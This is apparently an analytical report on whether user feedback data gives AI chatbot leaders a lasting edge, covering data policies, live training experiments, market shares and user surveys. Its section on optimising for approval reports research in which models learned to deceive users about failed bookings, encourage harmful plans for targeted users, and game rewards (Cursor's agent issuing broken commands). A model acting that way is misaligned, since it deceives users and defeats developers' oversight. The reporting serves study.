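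Google gives users of its Gemini chatbot a similar choice through a setting called Keep Activity, which lets Google train on their chats when it is on. When it is off, Google doesn't train on new chats unless the user sends feedback, according to the privacy notice quoted by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. BGR's *How To Stop Google Gemini From Training On Your Personal Chats* explains that, by default, Google also doesn't train on chats from accounts managed by businesses.

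In April 2026, GitHub began to train AI models on data from individual Copilot plans unless users opt out, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). The change doesn't affect Copilot's Business and Enterprise plans. GitHub may share the data with Microsoft, its owner, but not with outside model developers, according to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*.

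These terms weaken the link between having customers and having data. A developer could lead in sales to companies and still learn little from what those companies' employees type. When people reach a model through another company's product, that company may collect the feedback instead. The terms also describe only what developers are allowed to do, and developers may do much less.

### What live tests have measured

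*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the few published experiments in which researchers collected feedback from users, trained a new model on it, and then tested that model with users. The researchers, who worked at Meta, used the heart emoji that people can attach to the Meta AI chatbot's answers. Users gave hearts to about one answer in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which answers would get a heart, using a million examples, 10% of which had one.

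They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They rewarded all three for helpfulness and safety, as scored by reward models trained on data from paid annotators. The versions differed only in how much weight the training also put on predicted hearts.

| Weight on helpfulness | Weight on safety | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
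|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. The 28% gain is statistically well supported, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 37%. The interval for the smaller gain runs from just under 1% to 19%. The biggest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone.

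It is less clear that the chatbot became a better product. Han and colleagues found that, among new users, a share of hearts ten percentage points higher went with 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. But increasing a share of one in a thousand by 28% adds only 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, this would raise the odds by only about 0.02%. The effect would be larger if hearts were a sign of wider satisfaction among people who never react, which they could be. The live test counted hearts but not returning users.

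The experiment also gives a rough idea of how many users a developer needs. At one heart per thousand answers, the 100,000 hearts in the training data represent about 100 million answers. A service that gives a million answers a day would need about 100 days to collect that many hearts, while one that gives 100 million would need a day. This speed is a real advantage for a large developer, but a growing rival could overcome it.

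Large developers also have an advantage in testing. With 100,000 prompts for each version instead of a million, even the 28% gain would have narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. A small developer might therefore train a better model without being able to tell that it is better.

Cursor's gains from live use are smaller, but they come from tasks closer to real work. Its coding agent, Composer, reads files, runs commands and edits code for a programmer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes training it on live use, much as the company trains Tab, in cycles of about five hours. Each cycle uses billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process), and the new version must pass automatic tests before release. In a live comparison, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the programmer's code rose by 2.28%,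 and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The company doesn't report the sample size, the margin of error or the total improvement over many cycles.

GitHub's chief product officer, Mario Rodriguez, said that training on data from Microsoft's own employees had raised the rate at which users accept suggestions, according to The Decoder. This is evidence that usage data is valuable, but it also shows that a large company can get some of it from its own staff.

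### Extra data from a voting site

Developers can also collect user feedback through someone else's website. On Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the votes produce a public ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) trained three versions of a seven-billion-parameter model from the AI company Cohere, keeping the amount of training the same but varying the share of data that came from the site. The rest was ordinary training data for following instructions, doing mathematics, writing code and working in several languages.

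They then tested the three versions on 500 difficult questions from Arena users. A language model compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Raising the share of Arena data in the training mix from zero to 30% increased the win rate by 19 percentage points, and raising it from 30% to 70% added only 7 more. If no training example was repeated, the 30% mix contained about 50,000 examples from Arena, a small number for a company with millions of users. A developer of modest size could therefore have achieved most of the gain.

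The researchers see the flat exam scores as a sign that training had fitted the model to one leaderboard without improving it in general. In their sample, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 did reappear word for word in January 2025. But a model that gets better at answering what its users ask is more useful to them, even if its exam scores don't move. That would be an advantage for a company competing for those users.

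A developer would have to renew the advantage regularly, because what people ask also changes. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the site's total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A developer with a large store of old questions would have had few in Russian.

Access to the data was unequal. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of it, 68 times as much as the leading academic and non-profit laboratories combined. Developers that ran their own models saw every question users asked those models, whereas developers whose models ran on other companies' computers could often request only 20% of the data. Even a company with few customers could get more data by entering more models. When the researchers entered three test models instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

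### Why the signal is noisy

Researchers disagree on how much feedback conversations contain. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) hand-labelled 109 conversations from WildChat and a collection of Arena chats, and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages. This is much higher than Peng and colleagues' figure, partly because they counted rephrased requests and requests for more detail as feedback. When GPT-4o-mini sorted the messages into positive feedback, negative feedback and no feedback, it agreed with the human labels only 55% of the time.

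Positive feedback can also reward the wrong responses. In both collections, the requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average. Some came from people who were trying to get round a model's safeguards and thanked it when it complied.

Liu and colleagues then compared several ways of training two small models, Vicuna and Mistral. The table shows their results with WildChat conversations. MT-Bench is a set of 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench contains longer and more complex ones. Higher scores are better on both.

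| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Users' positive and negative reactions | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini's answers to random user prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini's answers, rewritten to address users' complaints | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on user reactions alone helped Mistral, which started from a low level, but did little or nothing for Vicuna. Training on a stronger model's answers to random prompts worked better in all four comparisons. Taking users' complaints into account helped on the short questions but hurt on the long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the longer requests were already clear, so a model that had learned to guess at unspoken wishes may have followed them less closely.

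Peng and colleagues got better results from the same source of conversations by filtering more heavily and using a reward model. Llama 3.1's average score on six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6. Most of the gain was on tests of writing and general helpfulness, with smaller gains in mathematics and almost none in general knowledge. With a conventional reward model, trained on pairs of answers that people had compared, the average rose only to 60.4. It reached only 58.6 when the model wrote all its answers before training began, instead of writing new ones as it learned.

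The two studies used different models and tests, so they can't show exactly how much the filtering contributed. But they suggest that skill in processing feedback can matter as much as having it, and the developer with the most users doesn't automatically have that skill.

### The missing learning curve

No one seems to have published a learning curve for a commercial chatbot. The Arena experiment has only three points, and it varied the mix of data rather than the total amount.

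The closest evidence on how a chatbot improves with more user feedback comes from reward models that Peng and colleagues trained on different amounts of data. They made two datasets of each size, one with ten times as many users as the other. The reward models became more accurate with more data, and at each size the one trained on data from more users did better. A developer with many users may therefore have an advantage over one with a few very active users, even if both collect the same number of messages. But the experiment used at most 186,000 ratings and measured how well a reward model chose between two answers. A chatbot's gains from more feedback could level off much sooner, especially if its developer already trains it in other ways.

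In the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Is GenAI Heading for a Tech Monopoly?*, Asoni, Farronato and colleagues compare the economics of different products and cautiously conclude that data feedback loops look weaker in generative AI than in search and social media. A click on a link is easy to count and use, while a long conversation is harder to turn into an improvement. This is a reasonable explanation for the noisy results, but it isn't a measurement of the loop.

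### What optimising for approval does

Training a model on approval can teach it to get approval by any means that works. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by repeatedly training Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models simulating users.

In one setting, the chatbot had to book a trip, but its booking tool always failed. The simulated users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see what the tool had done, so the chatbot learned to tell them it had made the booking. In another, users wanted support for harmful plans such as taking drugs, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. Both behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

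The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from details of their background and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else suitable advice. A developer looking at average behaviour could easily miss the harmful responses.

Some obvious fixes didn't work well. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, had little effect on the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot began to talk users out of travelling instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little or no change. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

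Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how common such behaviour would be among real users. Meta's later test with real users found a milder problem. People often give a heart as they end a conversation, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model version trained with the most weight on hearts began to say goodbye when nobody was leaving, in one case repeatedly to a user typing gibberish. Its scores for helpfulness and safety also fell. GPT-4o's flattery in 2025 showed that a problem of this kind can reach the public.

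Coding agents find other shortcuts. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. Later it began to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed both problems by changing how it calculated rewards. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to notice, because people trying to get work done will complain. That seems right for a coding agent that stops editing code, but complaints would be less help in detecting a chatbot that tells people what they want to hear.

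Refusals are particularly difficult to learn from user feedback because people tend to dislike them even when they are justified. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 ratings, about 0.3% of their data, in which users had objected to a proper refusal. With these corrections, their smaller reward model scored the refusal higher in 90% of test cases where refusing was right, compared with 29% without them. However, its accuracy on harmless requests that should be answered fell from 97% to 72%. Han and colleagues had less success with filtering and relied on a separate reward for safety.

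Learning from live use can require a developer to give users new versions often, and Cursor's five-hour cycle leaves little time for anything except automatic tests. The experiments by Williams and colleagues show that such tests can miss targeted manipulation. But feedback can also reduce the need to release a model in order to learn about it. Across ten earlier updates to Meta's chatbot, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts from real users. Meta could therefore use past reactions to reject a model its users would like less, before any of them saw it.

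### Substitutes for user feedback

A rival with few customers can pay people to rate answers. Even Meta, with its enormous number of users, gave most of the weight in its experiment to paid annotators' judgements. Conventional reward models, trained on carefully collected comparisons, perform about as well overall as the one Peng and colleagues built from conversations. Their model did better on some tests, such as judging an answer's accuracy regardless of its length and style, and worse on others.

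Developers get user ratings for free but must pay annotators. Annotators can follow detailed instructions, though, and the model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it, which makes that person's weaknesses harder to exploit. However, Han and colleagues point out that annotators may not want what ordinary users want.

Another model can do some of the rating. Developers already use simulated human feedback to train leading models, according to Williams and colleagues. This is cheap, and the number of judgements is limited only by the developer's computing budget. The quality of the feedback depends on the judge, however, and in the booking experiment the judge failed to detect the subtler kind of manipulation.

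A computer can check whether a program runs or a calculation is correct, so a developer can reward its own agents for solving such problems without needing any customers. Jackson and colleagues write that this is the main way developers train coding models, including Composer, and that it has worked very well. Where answers are easy to check, it probably weakens a leader's data advantage more than any other substitute for user feedback. It is less useful for judging whether an essay is moving or a plan suits a particular business.

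Distillation, training on another model's answers, lets a follower benefit directly from the leader's work. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's answers were better training material than users' reactions. The follower still needs realistic questions, but these can come from a public collection such as WildChat. A leader that has spent years learning from its users can therefore lose part of that advantage when followers train on the answers it sells, though it can try to prevent this by restricting access. Copying mostly helps a follower approach the leader, so a company that wants to overtake the leader will need something else.

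### Whether anyone can buy what live use provides

Abbott and Marar (2026), in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, argue that data are not currently a barrier to entry in generative AI. Developers can collect text from the web, license it or buy it from specialist firms, and investors have given newcomers hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars to do so. Computer-generated ("synthetic") data can fill some gaps. They add that having the right data for a task matters more than having a lot of it, and that better algorithms have often beaten larger stores of user data. They also object to the word "barrier", because they see the advantage a company gains by using data to make a better product as a normal result of competition.

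Their case is strongest for the general text that developers first train a model on. It is weaker for feedback on a model in use, which is a different kind of data, and they acknowledge that larger and more complex models may need larger and more varied sets of human feedback. A developer who can buy a million programs from a data broker still can't buy a record of how programmers reacted to a competitor's newest agent an hour ago.

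Cursor's engineers make the opposing case, that training on live use avoids two problems with simulation. They can imitate the computer on which an agent works fairly well, but find it much harder to imitate the person who directs it. Even the simulated computer has to be very convincing. In a conversation published with Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano says that a model can sometimes tell whether its environment is real and behaves differently if it is not.

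According to the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Cursor built Composer from an open-source model so that it could reach users quickly, then specialised the model on how they used it. A later version, Composer 2.5, cost an average of $0.44 per task in one comparison, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cost $4.14 at its highest setting. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 also outperformed Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 when those models ran at lower settings. A company with far fewer users than ChatGPT could therefore compete with the leading developers in its own field. Live feedback may have helped, but so did the open-source model and extensive training in simulated environments, and nobody has published how much each contributed.

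The evidence fits Abbott and Marar's view better for general chatbots than for agents. The known gains from user feedback are modest for chatbots, and several substitutes work about as well. Live use of agents provides feedback that is hard to buy, but the published gains of 2% to 3% are far too small to show that a rival couldn't catch up. If the advantage becomes large, it will belong to whichever company runs the product and sees users' reactions, which may not be the one that built the underlying model.

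Two changes could strengthen an early leader's hold in agents. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for hours at a time, with users responding less often but judging a finished result. This feedback would be scarcer and more informative, and a company with few users might wait a long time to collect enough. Cursor is also looking at ways to adapt Composer to individual organisations, which would be closer to within-user learning and the switching costs it brings. Companies that build coding assistants on another developer's model may face such costs too. Xu and colleagues give these companies' records of accepted and rejected suggestions as an example of experience that is hard to transfer to a rival's model.

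## Market shares, usage records and user surveys

ChatGPT still leads on every worldwide measure and has more users than ever, but rivals have taken most of the recent growth. Among programmers and companies that pay for models by the amount they use, the leading model changes often. If learning from users had locked in the early leader, ChatGPT should have kept nearly all of its early advantage.

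### ChatGPT's share of consumer use

In September 2023, Vipra and Korinek wrote that one company had most of the market. Two years later, AI services together were receiving roughly seven billion website visits a month, 76% more than a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Chatbots are now rivaling social networks*. ChatGPT's lead was starting to shrink. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* estimates that ChatGPT's share of visits to AI websites fell from about 76% in June 2025 to 53% in May 2026. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* uses Similarweb's traffic estimates to compare seven chatbots' websites up to October.

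| Month | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 76.5% | 5.6% | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| May 2025 | 79.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 6.3% |
| October 2025 | 73.1% | 14.0% | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| January 2026 | 64.5% | 23.3% | 2.3% | 3.4% |
| April 2026 | 54.7% | 27.4% | 8.2% | 4.1% |
| July 2026 | 55.3% | 27.3% | 9.8% | 3.5% |
| October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | 3.5% |

ChatGPT's share reached its lowest point, 53.7%, in May 2026 and has recovered slightly. Its monthly visits stayed between 5.35 and 6.17 billion from July 2025 to October 2026. The seven sites together received 27% more visits in October 2026 than a year earlier, and Gemini and Claude account for all of that increase. The comparison leaves out Meta AI and large Chinese chatbots such as Doubao, so each product's share of all chatbot use is lower than its share in the table.

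The market research firm Sensor Tower counts people instead of visits and includes apps as well as websites. By this measure, ChatGPT's share first fell below half in March 2026, according to *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026). By the end of May, ChatGPT had 46.4%, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3% (Tech Newsday, *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground*, 2026). ChatGPT had more than 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini 662 million and Claude 245 million.

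Each product's share matches its number of users divided by a total of about 2.4 billion. That total seems to be the sum of all the products' users, which would count someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini twice. Suppose 100 people use only ChatGPT, and 50 of them start using Gemini as well. ChatGPT's share falls from 100% to 67%, even though it still has all 100 users.

Other measures give quite different results.

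| Measure | Date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App market share (Apptopia) | January 2026 | 45.3% | 25.2% | – |
| Users of apps and websites (Sensor Tower) | End of May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Sessions on apps and websites, six chatbots (Graphite) | September 2026 | over 81% | under 10% | under 10% |
| Website visits, seven chatbots (Momentic) | October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% |

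The Apptopia figures come from Fortune (2026), which reports that ChatGPT's share of the app market was 69.1% a year earlier. A smaller product's share can also depend heavily on the measure used. In January 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok had 15.2% of the app market but only 3.5% of website visits.

The highest estimate of ChatGPT's share, more than 81% of sessions, comes from the marketing firm Graphite and is described in EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). Graphite counts every session on a website or mobile app, including 61 billion for ChatGPT in September 2026. ChatGPT received about 5.9 billion website visits that month, so roughly nine-tenths of its sessions must have been in the app. Graphite's *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think* argues that reports based on web data alone miss most AI use. But opening an app for a few seconds may count as a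 session, and the estimate probably misses people who use Gemini inside other Google products.

The amount of use probably matters more to the data feedback loop than the number of users, because someone who chats every day supplies more feedback than someone who visits once a month. Huang reports that people spend an average of about 215 minutes a month on ChatGPT, 120 on Claude and 100 on Gemini. ChatGPT has 55% of the three products' combined monthly users and, if these averages apply to all of those users, 71% of the total time spent. OpenAI's lead in data could therefore be considerably larger than its lead in users.

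None of these figures measures revenue, which can be divided very differently. 凤凰网's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026), a Chinese report on the Sensor Tower study, adds that 13% of Claude's users pay for a subscription, the highest rate in the industry. Claude's share of subscription revenue is therefore probably larger than its share of users.

### How far a shrinking lead counts against lock-in

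In February 2025, ChatGPT's website received almost 14 times as many visits as Gemini's. By October 2026, it received 2.3 times as many. In the strongest version of lock-in, such as Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, a firm that has fallen far behind never regains more than a negligible share. Gemini's recovery is hard to reconcile with that version if the market had already tipped by early 2025.

The decline is weaker evidence about the loop itself. In the feedback calculation above, a 10:1 lead shrinks even with a feedback strength of 1.2 if the follower's product attracts twice as many users on its own merits. Google has capable researchers, a lot of money and billions of existing customers. User feedback may have slowed ChatGPT's decline but not prevented it, and nobody can observe how ChatGPT would have done without the feedback.

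User data can also be valuable without protecting the leader if rivals have plenty of their own. Gemini has 662 million monthly users and, because the learning curve flattens, is probably well past the point where a shortage of conversations would hold it back. Google lost some early data by arriving late, but it still seems able to catch up.

DeepSeek's record shows that a sudden gain in users doesn't always start a lasting feedback loop. Its share of visits was 12.1% in February 2025, just after its chatbot attracted worldwide attention, but fell to 4.2% within eight months.

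### Google's existing customers

Gemini took most of the share that ChatGPT lost on the web. Similarweb attributes this to "distribution it already owns", meaning Google's search engine, Android phone software and Workspace office programs. PPC Land's *ChatGPT's lead shrinks as Gemini surges in AI traffic war* reports that Google added Gemini to all of these and to Gmail during 2025, and agreed in January 2026 to supply models for Apple's AI features. EMARKETER's *Google and ChatGPT’s shared audience lets AI influence discovery without unseating search* reports a 95% overlap between ChatGPT's users and Google's. Google can therefore offer Gemini to nearly everyone who uses ChatGPT without persuading them to visit a new site.

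If distribution explains Gemini's growth, the decline in ChatGPT's share doesn't show that the market is open to newcomers. ChatGPT's early lead in chatbots would have lost ground to Google's older lead in search and phones. Google also learns from the users it gains this way, so a company with enough existing customers can benefit from a data feedback loop without being the first to release a chatbot.

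Similarweb's figures on Google search support the idea that people prefer AI in products they already use. Use of AI Overviews, the summaries that appear automatically above search results, has kept growing. Use of AI Mode, a conversational version of search that people have to choose, grew quickly, then levelled off and began to decline.

Google's distribution through Android and search doesn't fully explain Gemini's usage. Gemini's monthly users rose from 450 million in July 2025 to 650 million in October, around the time Google released a popular image generator. Google's products are common throughout Europe, yet in September 2026 Gemini had 44.8% of chatbot visits in Italy and only 14.3% in the United Kingdom. Worldwide, its share of visits fell in each of the four months after June 2026, although Google still controlled Android and search.

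Microsoft's experience is a clearer warning against relying on distribution. Its Copilot chatbot comes with Windows, the Edge browser and Microsoft 365, but the Copilot website receives only 0.7% of chatbot visits. Momentic cautions that this figure leaves out most Copilot use, which takes place inside those products. In spring 2026, US visits to the site roughly doubled for a few months, but about two-thirds of them ended after a single page. Momentic thinks another Microsoft product was probably sending people there. By October, visits had fallen back to their earlier level.

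Claude's growth is better evidence that a company without its own search engine or phones can win users. Its website had 197 million visits in October 2025 and 1.25 billion a year later. The biggest jump was in March 2026, when monthly visits more than doubled. OpenAI had just made an agreement with the US Department of War, while Anthropic had declined one. Huang reports that Americans removed the ChatGPT app at roughly three times the average rate in the week of 9 March, and that many seem to have moved to Claude. They left because of a political dispute rather than a sudden improvement in Claude, but this suggests that many users could switch within days when they had a reason.

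Claude's next jump, of 24% in October 2026, followed the release of three new Claude models in about two weeks. Better models could explain it, but the visit counts can't separate their effect from that of advertising. Anthropic spent almost 13 times as much on advertising in the United States in the first quarter of 2026 as it had a year earlier, and OpenAI spent about nine times as much. Companies wouldn't need to spend so heavily on attracting users if having more users were enough to keep them ahead.

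### Businesses and developers

OpenAI lost its early lead sooner among business customers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) reports that a mid-2025 survey of 150 technical leaders by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in the business market. Most of the respondents' organisations used several models. The Decoder's *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping* notes that Claude does much better among businesses than its web traffic suggests. Because the main developers don't train on business customers' data by default, a lead in this market brings less feedback than a lead among consumers.

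Records of paid use give a more detailed picture than surveys. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied use through Microsoft's Azure cloud service and OpenRouter, a service that lets customers reach hundreds of models through one connection. It found frequent turnover among the leading models and the companies that make them, and no single model dominated across all uses.

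Demirer and colleagues also found that a growing share of firms used several models, though most still did the bulk of their work with one. They think firms are mostly experimenting rather than settling into permanent use of several models. A firm that tries four models and then uses one for 95% of its work gives nearly all its feedback to one developer, so counting the models firms use exaggerates how evenly they spread their feedback among developers.

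Using daily OpenRouter records from January to April 2025, *Demand for LLMs* (2025) finds that people adopt improved models quickly after release and that demand settles within a few weeks. Some new models mainly replace older ones, while others bring in new use. In two coding apps and two chat apps, users of the same app chose a mix of models. Demand for particular models persists even though switching seems very easy, which the paper identifies as a puzzle.

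*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a study of OpenRouter use between May and September 2025. Closed models, which customers can use only through their developers or partners, accounted for about 80% of the tokens. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models, which anyone can download. Yet the open models achieved about 90% of the closed models' performance, and the study estimated that moving work to them could save the world economy around $25 billion a year.

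Customers' failure to take such a large saving looks like inertia, but they may also have had good reasons to pay for the last 10% of performance. By July 2026, the share of OpenRouter's traffic going to closed models from the four leading American laboratories had fallen to 23%, although their absolute use was still growing. The earlier percentage covers a slightly different group of models, but the drop is too large for that to be the main explanation.

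How strongly customers respond to price is less clear. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) compared models on OpenRouter and found that models priced 10% lower had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 10% price cut raises use by slightly more than 10% in the short run. The first figure probably understates the effect of one developer cutting its price, because it compares different models, and better models usually cost more. Neither figure is evidence of lock-in by itself, since a customer who keeps paying for an expensive model may think it is the best.

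OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily, by editing a line of code. A company that has built its software around one developer's service may have to test everything again. OpenRouter's records exclude people who use ChatGPT's own app and companies that buy directly from developers, so they are a poor guide to how easily those users can switch.

### A crowded leaderboard with different strengths

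Users lose little by leaving the leading model if its rivals are almost as good. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) measured how close the rivals are, using ratings of 422 models on LM Arena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena. The ratings work like chess ratings, so a model 100 points ahead should win about 64% of comparisons. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the tenth shrank by 53%, and the gap between the top model and the fiftieth shrank by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4 times.

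Raman and colleagues also tested whether developers catch up where they are weakest. For each new release, they compared the developer's previous gap to its best rival in a category, such as mathematics or creative writing, with its improvement in that category. An extra 10 points of gap was associated with 4.8 more points of improvement. Random error could account for part of this, since a model whose rating is low by chance will tend to be followed by one with a higher rating even if nothing has improved. They checked and found that random error alone didn't explain the pattern.

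A strong data feedback loop would produce the opposite if user data were the main source of quality. Raman and colleagues explain catching up by diminishing returns, where a developer gains less from each further investment in something it already does well. Their model does not include learning from users. Distillation could also help followers catch up. Ratings based on votes may converge partly because voters can no longer tell which of two good answers is better, even if one model is still much more capable on difficult work.

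The leading models still have different strengths. Raman and colleagues looked at 104 combinations of developer and category, allowing for each developer's overall strength and each category's difficulty. In 29 of them, the developer was either stronger than expected in every quarter or weaker in every quarter. Cohere's models, for example, were always relatively good at creative writing.

Use has become less concentrated as the ratings have converged. Raman and colleagues calculated the "effective number" of developers on OpenRouter by squaring each developer's share of tokens, adding up the squares and dividing one by the result. Four developers with 25% each give an effective number of four, while one with 97% and three with 1% each give about 1.06. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number grew by a factor of 2.7. Some of the traffic on OpenRouter went through a feature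 that chooses the model automatically, so it doesn't always reflect a customer's decision.

Specialised strengths could still support smaller feedback loops. Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming and technology made up more than 80% of the use of Anthropic's models on OpenRouter. If programmers choose Claude because it is good at code, Anthropic could learn more about code from those who let it train on their work, and stay ahead there while losing elsewhere. The leaderboard gives this idea only limited support, because differences between developers' strengths grew at first but then shrank, and strong specialised loops should have kept widening them.

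### A survey of people who use several chatbots

The most direct evidence on multi-homing among individuals comes from a survey that Awan and colleagues ran in late 2025. They received 388 responses, but most of their comparisons use only the 237 from a second round, for which they added DeepSeek and Mistral to the list of products. Of the 170 people who gave complete answers about which products they used, 82.4% had used at least two in the previous six months, and 52.9% had used at least three.

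These percentages are almost certainly too high for the general public. Awan and colleagues recruited people mainly through Reddit groups about AI and productivity, and nearly 80% of respondents used a chatbot daily or almost daily. More than a quarter were software developers. Someone who discusses AI online is much more likely to have tried Claude or DeepSeek than someone who uses ChatGPT to write a letter once a month. The question also covered six months, so a person who mainly used another chatbot but tried Gemini once counts as a user of two products.

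The respondents gave Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek almost the same average rating, between 3.78 and 3.80 out of 5. But the 100 ChatGPT users whose first chatbot it was rated it 4.16, while the 39 who had used another one first gave it 2.82. Awan and colleagues suggest that people judge later products by the first one they used. If that were the whole explanation, being first would be very valuable even if the developer learned nothing from its users.

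The comparison can't establish this because people who started with ChatGPT, disliked it and left more than six months earlier weren't asked to rate it. If 40 such people had been included and had given it an average rating of 2, the first group's average would have fallen to 3.54, and the difference between the groups would have been 0.72 instead of 1.34.

The second group is also unusual, because most people begin with ChatGPT. Those who didn't may have had particular needs or disliked the company. Only 12 of the 139 ChatGPT users said they had switched to it from another main chatbot, so at least 27 of the 39 people in the second group must have started using it without switching. Many of them probably used it alongside a chatbot they preferred. Their low rating of ChatGPT could be why they never made it their main chatbot.

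Survivorship bias also complicates the evidence on switching. Of the 14 people who had made Claude their main chatbot after using another, 11 came from ChatGPT, as did 18 of the 21 who had switched to Gemini. Most people try ChatGPT first, so it would probably supply most switchers even if its users were not especially dissatisfied. Measuring how many users ChatGPT loses would require following the same people over time.

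### Habit, price and stored history

Habit and brand could keep people with ChatGPT even if its rivals are just as good. In the survey, ChatGPT users rated interface design as the most important factor in their choice, at an average of 4.06 out of 5, compared with 3.55 for the quality of its answers. Familiarity may account for some of that preference. Some search users stayed with Bing after a two-day trial because of inattention, which could just as easily keep chatbot users from trying an alternative.

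People seem less attached when they imagine paying more. Awan and colleagues asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. About 44% would keep their plan, 22% would choose a cheaper one, 20% would move to a competitor and 14% would stop using AI tools. The price rise was hypothetical, so fewer people would probably follow through on a plan to change. Still, ChatGPT's paying users were about as ready to leave as Claude's, which gives no sign that the early leader's customers are more loyal.

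Stored history might make it harder for people to switch chatbots in future. A chatbot that remembers a person's projects, preferences and past conversations can give better answers without asking for the details again. Hagiu and Wright model this as within-user learning. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* lists stored history as a switching cost, because neither the history nor the personalisation built on it transfers easily to another provider.

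Letting users download their history would make switching easier only if another product could use it well. A short summary of someone's preferences is easy to copy into a new chatbot, but years of conversations may be difficult to reuse, especially if the old product has adapted to the user in ways the transcript doesn't show. People who use several chatbots divide their history between them, so each product has less information about them and is easier to leave.

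Memory was still a weakness of chatbots in late 2025. It was the second most common improvement respondents wanted, after the ability to make images and video. The recent decline in ChatGPT's share therefore happened before long-term memory had become very useful, and a similar decline might be slower among people whose chatbot has stored years of information about them.

### The few groups of users who stayed

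Aubakirova and colleagues at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz provide the largest study of how long people keep using particular models. They analysed records covering more than 100 trillion tokens. For the leading models, they grouped people by the month in which they first used the model and counted how many used it in each later month, including those who returned after skipping a month.

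Most groups of new users shrank quickly, but a few early ones didn't. About 40% of the people who began using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 were still using it in the fifth month, as were about 40% of those who began using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025. These shares were much higher than in later groups. Many of the first users of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, who started in July 2024, also stayed, while those who started later soon left.

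Aubakirova and colleagues think these people stayed because the model was the first to solve a problem that mattered to them. A company might try several models for checking contracts and find that they all make too many mistakes. When one finally works, the company builds its software and routines around it and has little reason to repeat the search. The researchers compare this to Cinderella's glass slipper, which fits only one person.

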